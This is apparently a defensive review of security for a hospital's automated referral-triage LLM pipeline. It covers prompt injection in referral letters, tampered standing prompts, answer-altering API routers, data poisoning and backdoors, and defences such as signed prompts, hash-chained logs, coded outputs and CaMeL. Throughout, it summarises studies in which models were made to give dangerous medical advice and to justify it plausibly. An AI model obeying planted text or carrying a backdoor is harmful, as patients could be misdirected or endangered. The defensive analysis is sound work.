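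In the first attack, the researchers added a malicious instruction to the ordinary prompt, where a user would not see it. Depending on the task, they instructed the model to advise against the vaccine, to prescribe ibuprofen together with warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), or to order a series of scans. In the second attack, they left the prompt unchanged and fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples that contained the harmful answers from the first attack. The table shows how often two of the eight models gave each kind of advice.

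| Advice | Model | Ordinary prompt | Instruction added | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine recommended | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| Vaccine recommended | Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug pair | GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| Dangerous drug pair | Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | GPT-4o | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

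The added instruction had the least effect on the drug advice of PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model, which suggested the dangerous pair for 11% of patients. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the model following instructions poorly, so the low rate is not evidence that the model is safer.

Training against planted instructions teaches models not to follow instructions from people without authority. It offers little protection when someone tampers with the standing prompt, because that prompt has the institution's authority.

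Models refuse some instructions from the institutions that deploy them. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) used system instructions to tell five models to answer health questions falsely and convincingly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave disinformation in 8 of 20 answers, and the other four models did so in all 20. Those models are now old. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Claude and ChatGPT resisted every attempt to obtain health disinformation, while four other products did not. That test covered consumer products, so it is weak evidence of how models respond to a hospital's standing prompt. A model that refuses to link vaccines to autism might still accept a more ordinary-looking rule, such as one that puts expensive patients last.

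Someone reading the answers may not notice the change. Yang and colleagues found that the altered models gave plausible clinical reasons for bad advice. When they asked GPT-4 to tell altered answers from clean ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the figure presumably means GPT-4 accepted almost every altered answer as clean.

Totals are also hard to interpret without earlier totals from the same pipeline. With the ordinary prompt, the eight models recommended the vaccine for anywhere from 8% to 100% of patients, so a low rate alone would not prove tampering. A sudden change in one pipeline's rate would be better evidence.

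### Reviewing and signing prompt changes

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In a statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its existing review process and promised further checks on employees who edit the prompt.

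To prevent this, software has to enforce the review. A second person can read the exact text of a new prompt and sign it with a cryptographic key that the prompt's writer does not hold. Each night, the referral program would check the signature before starting the model and stop if any character had changed. Hospitals may have to build this themselves, since *Prompt Fencing* (2025) observes that existing signing schemes protect the model file but not the prompts used with it. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) propose signed prompts that also carry a record of their origin. They report detecting every attack in their tests without a false alarm, but Rajagopalan works for a security vendor, and real attackers may try attacks the tests did not include.

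Developers often document prompt changes poorly. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined 1,262 changes in 243 open-source projects and found that developers had documented only 21.9% of them in the accompanying message. Some changes also introduced contradictions into the prompt. The study gives no reason to assume that hospitals keep better records than volunteer programmers, though they may. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes numbered releases, compulsory review and a log that links each output to the exact prompt version. If a hospital discovered a harmful sentence in March's prompt, it could use the log to find every patient the model had sorted under that version.

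A valid signature shows that someone approved a prompt but doesn't guarantee that the prompt is safe. Two people might collude, or approve a harmful rule in good faith. An administrator could also leave the prompt unchanged and alter which documents accompany it, or how the program converts the model's categories into places on the worklist. The hospital would need to review and sign the code that controls these steps too.

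Testing can catch some of what reviewers miss. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the prompt, the model or the document collection changes significantly. These tests would clearly reveal a shift as large as those in the table, but they might miss a rule aimed at a small group. If one letter in 200 concerns an expensive treatment, a test set of 100 randomly chosen letters has about a 61% chance (0.995^100) of including none. An insider who knows the test letters can also write a rule that affects none of them.

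### Logs that the administrator cannot alter

Someone who can change the prompt can often edit the log as well. Rajagopalan and Rao make such edits detectable with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of text, and any change to the text almost certainly produces a different one. In a hash chain, software calculates each fingerprint from the new log entry and the previous fingerprint:

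hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If an administrator rewrites the entry for 3 March, the fingerprints for that entry and every later one no longer match. An administrator with full control could recalculate the whole chain, so an auditor or another organisation must regularly copy the latest fingerprint.

An administrator might also prevent the software from making a log entry. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) addresses this for tool calls with a system that runs a tool only after software has checked, signed and logged the request. A hospital could apply the same rule to its worklist and accept a category only if it has a matching log entry.

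Such a log preserves false entries as reliably as true ones. It can record when the prompt changed and who approved the change, but someone independent still has to read the new wording and recognise any danger.

### Text changed on its way to the model

Someone may also alter a prompt after it leaves the hospital's program, so the log may contain an answer to text the program never sent. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of attack in conversations with simulated patients, and it succeeded in 102 of 108 trials. They ran 12 scenarios three times on each of three models. Their software added hidden text at the third turn of a six-turn conversation, and they judged the treatment recommended at the fourth. Some of the text used the patient's own details to make a poor treatment seem suitable. For the most dangerous drugs, the text cited invented guidelines or research.

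GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite each gave the harmful recommendation in all 36 trials, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of its 36. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the harmful advice persisted in 75 of the 108 trials.

Lee and colleagues report success in 33 of 36 extremely high-harm trials and 42 of 45 high-harm ones, both above 90%. They probably swapped the two labels, since their list has five extremely high-harm scenarios, which makes 45 trials, and four high-harm ones, which makes 36.

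In the follow-up test on flagship models, the researchers simulated malicious code in the patient's browser. The referral pipeline is not exposed to this attack because it has no browser and patients do not type into it. But someone who controls other software between the hospital and the model could still alter a letter or the standing prompt, and a signature check at the hospital would not detect changes made after the check.

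The success rates do not carry over to the referral model. The tested models wrote free-text advice for patients who asked directly for a treatment, while the referral model chooses an urgency category. The six-turn persistence result does not apply to a pipeline that starts afresh with each letter. Newer models have also replaced the flagship models used in the follow-up test.

### Answers changed on the way back

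*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) explains that an intermediary can change a model's proper answer before the customer's software receives it, so an attacker on the connection does not need to deceive the model. In the referral pipeline, the intermediary could replace "urgent" with "routine" and keep the required format. Training the model would not prevent this, because the change happens after the model has answered.

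Many organisations reach models through API routers, intermediaries that offer several companies' models through one address. Ordinary encryption does not protect against these routers, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The customer's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens another to the model's provider, so every request and answer is readable at the router.

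Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid and 400 free routers. Nine inserted malicious code into the model's answers, and 17 accessed cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The researchers also found that no provider enforces a cryptographic check that would reveal such changes. A hospital is unlikely to buy access from the online marketplaces where the researchers found the paid routers, so the share that inserted malicious code, about 2%, is a poor guide to the hospital's risk. But attackers can compromise a legitimate router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes how, in March 2026, attackers got malicious code into the LiteLLM router's request pipeline, where it could read every request and response on the affected systems.

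One of the malicious routers altered answers only after 50 requests, and another targeted sessions in which software ran commands without asking a person. A hospital that tested the first router on 40 letters would find nothing wrong, but its first full night of 200 letters would pass the threshold. The second router would single out agents that act in background runs.

The simplest precaution is to connect directly to the model's provider and have the program verify the provider's identity. A hospital that needs a router could use a design like AEGIS, built by Xie and colleagues. AEGIS handles readable text only inside an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. The processor issues a signed statement identifying the code the enclave is running, and the customer's software checks that statement before sending anything. The researchers tested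 four kinds of attack, all of which succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added about six milliseconds to each request.

The signed statement identifies the code but does not show that the code is harmless, so someone has to inspect it first. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in the code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. The operator can still make requests fail, which could leave the worklist incomplete. The design also depends on the provider being honest. If somebody changed a blood result before the letter reached the hospital, an authenticated connection would deliver the false result unchanged.

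### Backdoors and poisoned training data

The supplier's model may be unsafe. In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to a model's training data, often to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A pipeline without human prompts is still exposed because the trigger can arrive in a document. The trigger might even be an ordinary phrase, such as the name of a clinic, that honest staff would include in every letter.

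In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data, and 100 were too few. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents of about 1,680 tokens each made up 0.00016% of their 260 billion training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain share of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison.

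Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Their experiments covered only simple backdoors, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted during a model's initial training would survive the safety training that normally follows. They followed up some of the backdoors with further training on clean data, which gradually weakened them.

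Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that harmful medical advice required a high proportion of poisoned examples. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were harmful. The two findings may be compatible. Yang and colleagues used no trigger, so the clean and poisoned examples gave opposite answers to the same kind of question, and the poisoned ones had to outweigh the clean ones. A backdoor avoids this conflict because the clean examples don't contain the trigger. Yang and colleagues also drew their examples from the same 1,000 notes, so the number of poisoned examples rose along with their share.

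Medical exams are a poor way to detect whether a model has been fine-tuned on poisoned answers or edited directly. Yang and colleagues used three sets of medical questions to compare versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean answers with versions fine-tuned on poisoned ones. The poisoned versions scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher, and a hospital with only the poisoned version would have no clean score for comparison. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, without harming its performance on other medical tasks.

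### Insiders who supply training data

Poisoning a model may not require access to its supplier. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that radiology technicians, records staff and data analysts could poison medical AI during their ordinary work, because they help create the data it learns from.

The measured evidence comes from 41 earlier security studies. In these studies, 100 to 500 poisoned samples were typically enough to compromise a model, with attack success rates of at least 60%. The experiments took place in laboratories or simulations, and many used general text or images instead of hospital records.

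The rest of the analysis consists of eight hypothetical attacks. Abtahi and colleagues have medium confidence in five and low confidence in three. In one low-confidence scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics and describe scripted symptoms. AI scribes record the visits accurately, and the hospital later trains its other models on the records. The researchers put the cost at $20,000 to $200,000 and estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect data poisoning. Both figures are expert judgements, and no documented attack supports them. Their suggestion that privacy law could slow detection is more plausible, because finding a group of false patients means comparing many people's records, which hospitals often avoid for fear of breaking the rules.

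These insiders can poison a model only if the hospital trains one on their data. The referral model does not learn from the letters it reads, so a clerk who falsifies a hundred records may harm those patients but does not change the model. If the hospital fine-tuned the model each year on the corrections staff make to the worklist, however, false corrections could change it. Someone entering corrections could add 250 false ones in a year by making about one per working day.

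### Tracing where a model came from

Goh and colleagues recommend that suppliers document a model's origin, its training data and every later modification. The hospital's IT security staff would check this documentation and test for backdoors, while a clinical governance committee would oversee tests of the model's medical reasoning. If a model failed late in the process, the hospital would investigate before rejecting it, because the failure might reveal a sophisticated attack.

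A hospital that runs a downloaded model can also compare the file's fingerprint with the one its publisher released. This would catch a file that someone had replaced or edited after publication, but not a model that the publisher had unknowingly trained on poisoned data. A hospital that reaches a model over the internet has no file to check and must rely on the provider.

Backdoor tests can miss a trigger that the testers do not think to try, and retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goh and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which backdoors survived the usual safety training. Yang and colleagues found that poisoned fine-tuning left unusually large values in a model's added weights, but testers need a clean version for comparison to recognise them. Rewording the prompts reduced the success of poisoned fine-tuning by an average of 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama 3.3. When the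 attacker had included reworded prompts in the training data, the reduction was only 10% for GPT-4o, and there was no reduction for Llama.

Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models and investigating any sudden change in how often they disagree. They have not tested this, and models trained on the same poisoned data might agree on the wrong answer. A hospital could try a simpler version whenever its supplier releases an update, by running the old and new models on the same letters for a few weeks and having a nurse read any letters the two models sort differently. This would expose a new backdoor only if its trigger appeared in those letters.

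## Designs that limit what planted text can do

A hospital cannot be sure that its letters contain no planted text or that its model has no backdoors, but it can limit the harm either could do. This is easier with a pipeline that runs without human prompts than with a chat assistant. A chat assistant must be ready for almost any request, so it needs many tools and some freedom to choose among them. The referral program does the same job every night, so its programmers know in advance which steps the job takes, what data each step needs and what form the answer should have. They can write all of this into ordinary software that no letter can change.

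Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six designs based on the rule that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, and they doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably safe with current models. They support the designs by reasoning through ten example applications, not by testing them against attacks.

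### What each design blocks and costs

The strictest design gives the model a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to send a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text planted in the order database cannot affect the model, because the model never reads the database. However, programmers must foresee every useful action, and the model cannot interpret any data. A hospital cannot use this design for referral letters, because the model has to read them.

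A looser design makes the model commit to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss, the assistant plans one tool call to read the calendar and another to send an email to the boss's address. A sentence planted in a calendar entry cannot add another call, but it can change the body of the email. The assistant also cannot change the plan when it finds something unexpected. In the referral pipeline, programmers can write the plan instead of the model.

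Processing each document in isolation stops one document from affecting the others. A separate model call, with no tools, reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary software then combines the answers, or a second model does so without seeing the documents. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects invoices for an accounts department. A malicious file can be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot make the agent send other files to a stranger. The drawback is that the model cannot compare documents, so it would not notice if two clinics disagreed about the same patient.

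The nightly pipeline already reads each letter separately, but it loses much of the benefit by passing free-text explanations to the model call that drafts the worklist.

When a task needs both untrusted text and powerful tools, the designer can divide it between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads the untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, the privileged model receives only a label for it, and ordinary software fills in the address when the email is sent. Planted text can still supply the wrong address. The privileged model also cannot react to anything in the document, however important.

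A designer can also have the system delete text once it is no longer needed. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to win a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's words before writing the reply. The added text has no influence on the reply, but the system also can't use anything helpful the customer mentioned when it writes the reply.

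### Replacing a patient's words with a form

One of the ten applications is a telemedicine service in which a patient describes symptoms to a model, which then searches a medical database. If the model finds no suitable answer, it sends a summary to a doctor and rewrites the doctor's diagnosis in plain language. The database and the doctor are trustworthy, but the patient may not be. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the danger that a patient could plant text that changes how the model presents the diagnosis, so that the service appears to give false or offensive advice.

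The first improvement deletes the patient's message before the model reads the doctor's reply. But the model's summary of the symptoms remains, and it may still contain planted text. A doctor who reads the summary would probably notice an obvious instruction, but not one written in invisible characters. Deleting the summary as well stops planted text from reaching the final answer this way, but then the answer cannot refer to anything the patient said. Planted text could also still distort the summary the doctor reads.

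The last version replaces the free-text summary with a form that has no open-ended fields. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that this prevents injections in the summary and keeps most of the service's usefulness, provided that a rigid form can describe the symptoms. That condition is hard to meet in medicine. A form also doesn't prevent false entries, so a patient who invents chest pain will still have that box ticked.

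### The referral letters as codes

In the referral pipeline, the same idea would restrict the model that reads a letter to returning an urgency from 1 to 4 and a value of "yes", "no" or "not stated" for each of 20 findings, such as swollen joints or a raised C-reactive protein. Ordinary software would reject any other answer, sort the patients and build the worklist, so the second model call would no longer be needed. The nurse would see a short explanation that software had assembled from the codes.

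Suppose a letter contains a planted order to email patient records to a stranger, and the model tries to obey. The order has no effect because the model has no email tool, it has received only one patient's data, and the program discards any output other than a number from 1 to 4 and 20 coded values. This protection does not depend on the model's resistance to injection, so it works as well for an old Llama model as for the newest one.

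The codes are also too limited to pass an instruction on. Each answer is one of 4 × 3²⁰ possibilities, or about 14 billion, so it conveys only about 34 bits of information, roughly as much as four typed characters. The protection would fail if the program saved rejected answers in full and another model later summarised the error log, because planted text could then reach that model.

A planted order to put the patient in the most urgent category is different, because 1 is a permitted answer. The hospital could stop the model from following such an order directly by having software calculate the urgency from the findings the model reports. The model could then change the patient's category only by reporting a false finding, which the nurse could check against the letter. But a fixed rule removes judgement from cases that need it, and Roberts's rheumatologists often disagreed about urgency.

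No format helps against the false C-reactive protein of 80, because the model would correctly code it as raised. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar weakness in a system that screens job applications. An applicant can still improve their own ranking with a dishonest résumé, but they cannot lower anyone else's score, and they could achieve as much by sending a more impressive résumé. These limits are less reassuring for referrals, because the person who writes the letter is not the patient, and a false normal result could move a seriously ill patient down the list.

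Fixed codes also lose information from honest letters. A family doctor might write that a patient has stopped eating since his wife died, or describe a rare disease that is not among the 20 findings. The hospital could add a free-text field for such remarks, provided that only the nurse, and never a model, reads it. Planted text in that field could still mislead her, but it could not instruct any software.

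Tests of other systems support using ordinary code to check a model's output. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets across nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When the application's code checked each response before delivery, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Checking would be harder in a hospital, because software that can search for a known secret cannot recognise a wrong urgency rating.

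Wrong answers are also easier to cause than wrong actions. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), an attacker had up to 64 attempts per task to manipulate agents that read web pages. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the attacker succeeded in 40.6% of tasks where the goal was to change the agent's answer, but only 7.9% where the goal was to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81.4% and 28.5%. A hospital that takes away the referral model's tools therefore blocks the attacks that these models already resist better. An attacker could still change the urgency category, because it is an answer.

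### CaMeL

Some tasks cannot do without tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, extends the two-model design to agents that need them. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. A hospital agent that posts appointment letters can serve as an example:

1. The privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the referral, extracts the patient's address and sends the appointment letter there.
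2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the address, the quarantined model finds it in the referral. The interpreter stores it as a value that the privileged model never sees.
4. Each value carries tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from the value inherits them.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tags and allows or refuses the call.

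Planted text in the referral cannot add a step to the program, but it can replace the address. A policy against sending patient details to any address found only in a referral could prevent the resulting leak. It would also stop the appointment letter from reaching a patient who had just moved.

Tests on AgentDojo show this trade-off. In this benchmark, agents do tasks such as banking and office work while some of the data they read contains planted instructions. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. The table adds results from *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Agent-Sentry* (2026).

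| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, checks off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 239 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, checks off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 378 of 382 |
| Garby and colleagues, checks on, either model | 18 of 48 (38%) | all 588 |
| *SecureClaw* | 29 of 97 (30%) | all 629 |
| *Agent-Sentry* | 31% | 99.3% |

In the banking tests, turning on the checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped the few attacks that still worked. Dividing the work between two models had already blocked the rest. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that a plan for the task alone would never include. All three groups were presenting their own competing systems, so they had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best results.

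CaMeL is also slower and more expensive than simpler defences. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, for the median task, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. In *Agent-Sentry*'s comparison, CaMeL took 26.6 seconds per task and Agent-Sentry took 4.3.

A fixed pipeline should lose less usefulness than these tests suggest. CaMeL's privileged model writes a new program for every request, and a policy may then block a necessary step. The referral pipeline needs only one program, which programmers can write by hand and check for such conflicts before launch.

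Some of the lost tasks require acting on untrusted data, such as paying a bill described in a file. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can make explicit exceptions for such tasks. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs, and across three models only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the attacker replaced the bill with a false one. Tracking where the data came from cannot expose the fraud, because the agent was supposed to take the payment details from that file. A false blood result in a referral letter creates the same problem.

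CaMeL's tracking can also miss private information. Garby and colleagues describe a program that first assumes a bank customer is rich and changes this assumption only if the balance is low. If the customer is rich, the program never changes the assumption, so CaMeL doesn't mark it as private and the program can reveal it by email.

Protection can also fail when agents pass text to each other. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database had no effect on the agent that read the database or the one that wrote the summary. But the summary became part of the request to the third agent, which treated it as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

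Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and 0.0% with separate channels. The agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, though the drop was modest for the strongest models. The experiments used no policy checks, so these rates reflect only the separation of plans from data.

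### Filters and attackers who adapt

A hospital may prefer a filter to a redesign because it can put a filter in front of an existing model. Filters often perform very well in tests that use a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive attacker revises the planted text after seeing how the defence responds.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Two of the simplest defences mark the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, or repeat the task after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95%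 of the time. Of four filters that look for planted instructions, adaptive attacks got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The researchers still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These rates are close to the worst case for a referral clinic, because the automated attacker could see each filter's verdict and confidence score, which the sender of a letter cannot. In *BrowseSafe++*, the attacks succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks before the attacker began revising them. But a criminal can buy a commercial filter and practise on it, so a hospital that uses a standard product should not count on secrecy.

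Newer filters remove the suspicious passage and keep the rest of the document. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks written by hand succeeded less than 1% of the time, although some automated ones got through by resembling part of the ordinary task. An attacker who knew the full design of the filter in *MINE* (2026) succeeded 4.8% of the time on one set of documents and 23.2% on another, where the model also answered only 65% of questions correctly. A filter that performs well on short letters may therefore do worse on other material, such as long extracts from a patient's record.

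### Training models to ignore planted text

Training can teach a model to read labelled data without obeying instructions in it. The best-known open model of this kind, Meta-SecAlign, learned from simple planted instructions. Fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time on AgentDojo, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate to 96%. Two papers from October 2026 try to correct the model's weaknesses.

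Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, found a problem in the training goal. To preserve a model's abilities, developers usually penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Meta-SecAlign's training applied this penalty to documents with planted text, where the original behaviour was to obey. SecPO instead compares the model's answer to a poisoned document with the original model's answer to the clean version:

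π_target(answer | poisoned document) = π_original(answer | clean document)

Here π is the probability that a model gives a particular answer. The target model would respond as if nobody had planted any text. The researchers also trained on stronger attacks, choosing the best of 240 attempts for each example.

They then gave an attacker 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The attacker succeeded in 81.3% of cases against the undefended Qwen3.6-27B, 78.8% against a version with Meta-SecAlign's training and 8.8% against the SecPO version. The SecPO model did about as well as the original on ordinary tasks.

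In one medical test, planted text told the model to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The SecPO model correctly diagnosed internal haemorrhoids, while the Meta-SecAlign version diagnosed a different disease. Such attacks are hard to resist because the planted instruction concerns the same subject as the real task. Across 481 such cases, they succeeded 12.3% of the time against SecPO and 55.1% against Meta-SecAlign. The medical test used a planted instruction, so it does not show that SecPO would resist a false blood result.

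In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed how the model distributes its attention. A language model has many small components, called attention heads, that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The researchers gave every head adjustable settings that can reduce the weight of untrusted tokens. A head that helps the model follow instructions can then give little weight to a referral letter, while other heads still draw facts from it.

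A separate model trained to write attacks had a highest success rate against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, of 97% without a defence, 85% with Meta-SecAlign's training and 10% with the new method. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 99%, 82% and 1%. An attacker with a copy of the defended model could still break it, but needed about three times as much computing power to succeed in half of the cases. This risk is relevant to hospitals that run a model anyone can download.

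The defended model also reported fewer attacks. In a test that asked agents to flag planted instructions in emails, detection fell from 11.0% to 3.1%. A background run could therefore resist an attack without anyone at the hospital learning about it.

Even the newest frontier models remain vulnerable to a persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 cooperating agents to search for planted text that would make a model take an unrelated action. Most of the actions were harmless, such as logging invented vital signs, so a model could not resist simply by recognising danger. This resembles the referral problem, where choosing a different urgency also looks harmless. The table shows the share of 100 scenarios in which every attack failed, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker.

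| Model under attack | After 150 attempts | After up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 1% | 1% |

Privacy rules push many hospitals towards open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. The attacker's ability mattered too. Weaker Gemini models almost never defeated Gemini 4 Argon in 150 attempts, so a defence that holds this year may fail when attackers have better models. The attackers could see the result of every attempt, and Kurakin and colleagues had switched off Google's defences outside the model. They advise developers not to rely on the model's resistance alone.

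An attacker who practises on a different model from the one a hospital uses succeeds less often. When Shilov and colleagues trained an attacker against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, it succeeded 95% of the time against that model, 27% against the version with Meta-SecAlign's training and 1% against GPT-5.6 Luna. A hospital therefore gains some protection by keeping its choice of model private, but loses it if a supplier's website names the model.

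### A standing prompt in place of a request

Some defences check whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. MELON, one of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with the request replaced by an instruction to summarise the data. If both runs produce the same tool call, the data probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a related system, AttriGuard, which replays runs to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted text. A background run has no user request, so these systems would need something else to compare against.

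The standing prompt can technically serve as the trusted prompt. The method of Shilov and colleagues normally treats both system and user prompts as trusted, and SecPO needs only labels that separate the trusted prompt from the data. The referral program can supply these labels reliably because it assembles the whole input itself. Labels are less reliable in a chat, where a user might paste a stranger's text into a trusted message.

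A narrow standing prompt may even work better than a user's request because it stays the same every night, so the hospital can list the permitted actions once and block everything else. Progent works this way, checking tool calls against rules outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that standard attacks succeeded against it 4.2% of the time and an adaptive attack 2.6%. The adaptive attack was weak, however, so its low success rate may not reflect the strength of the defence.

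A fixed prompt also lets an attacker tailor planted text to it. Attacks on the MELON defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did. Someone who learned both the referral clinic's prompt and its defence could prepare one text and reuse it for months.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that defences should check whether an agent's behaviour fits the user's task instead of judging each piece of data separately. This check can reveal only departures from the task. It would help against a planted order to send an email, but not against an order to choose category 1, because the referral prompt asks for an urgency category and a wrong one still looks like what the hospital requested.

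A broad standing prompt offers even less to compare with. Armitage's letter-processing agent, for example, is supposed to take some actions in response to an honest letter. Garby and colleagues saw the risk in a banking task that told CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. With the policy checks off, planted text in the file could then determine which branch ran, even though the program itself never changed. A hospital could avoid this by listing the few actions that a letter may trigger, such as booking an appointment for the patient it names, and sending all other requests to staff.

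## Hospitals and other closed institutions

Many hospitals keep their record systems on a closed network, which has no open connection to the internet. If the referral model ran on one, a planted instruction to email patient records to a stranger would fail because the model could not reach the stranger, but one to put a patient in the most urgent category could still work because the worklist is inside the hospital.

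A closed network restricts where information goes, but some of the text on it still comes from outside, including referral letters, scanned documents and messages that patients send through the hospital's website. Doctors also copy passages from old letters into new notes, so an outsider's sentence may later appear under a hospital employee's name and pass a filter that accepts everything written by staff.

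### LLENS at Hokkaido University Hospital

*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes LLENS, a closed-network system that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run on its internal network since 14 September 2026. A single server holds Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, and the software that lets it read files, search hospital manuals, analyse data and produce documents. Staff type requests to LLENS, but its main security controls restrict the software rather than the person typing, so they would work equally well in a run without human prompts.

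Outside text reaches LLENS through attachments. In one demonstration, the team gave it a scan of a fictional referral letter. The model transcribed the patient's details, history and seven laboratory results without error, and pointed out five abnormal values. It can therefore also read a sentence that someone has planted in such a letter.

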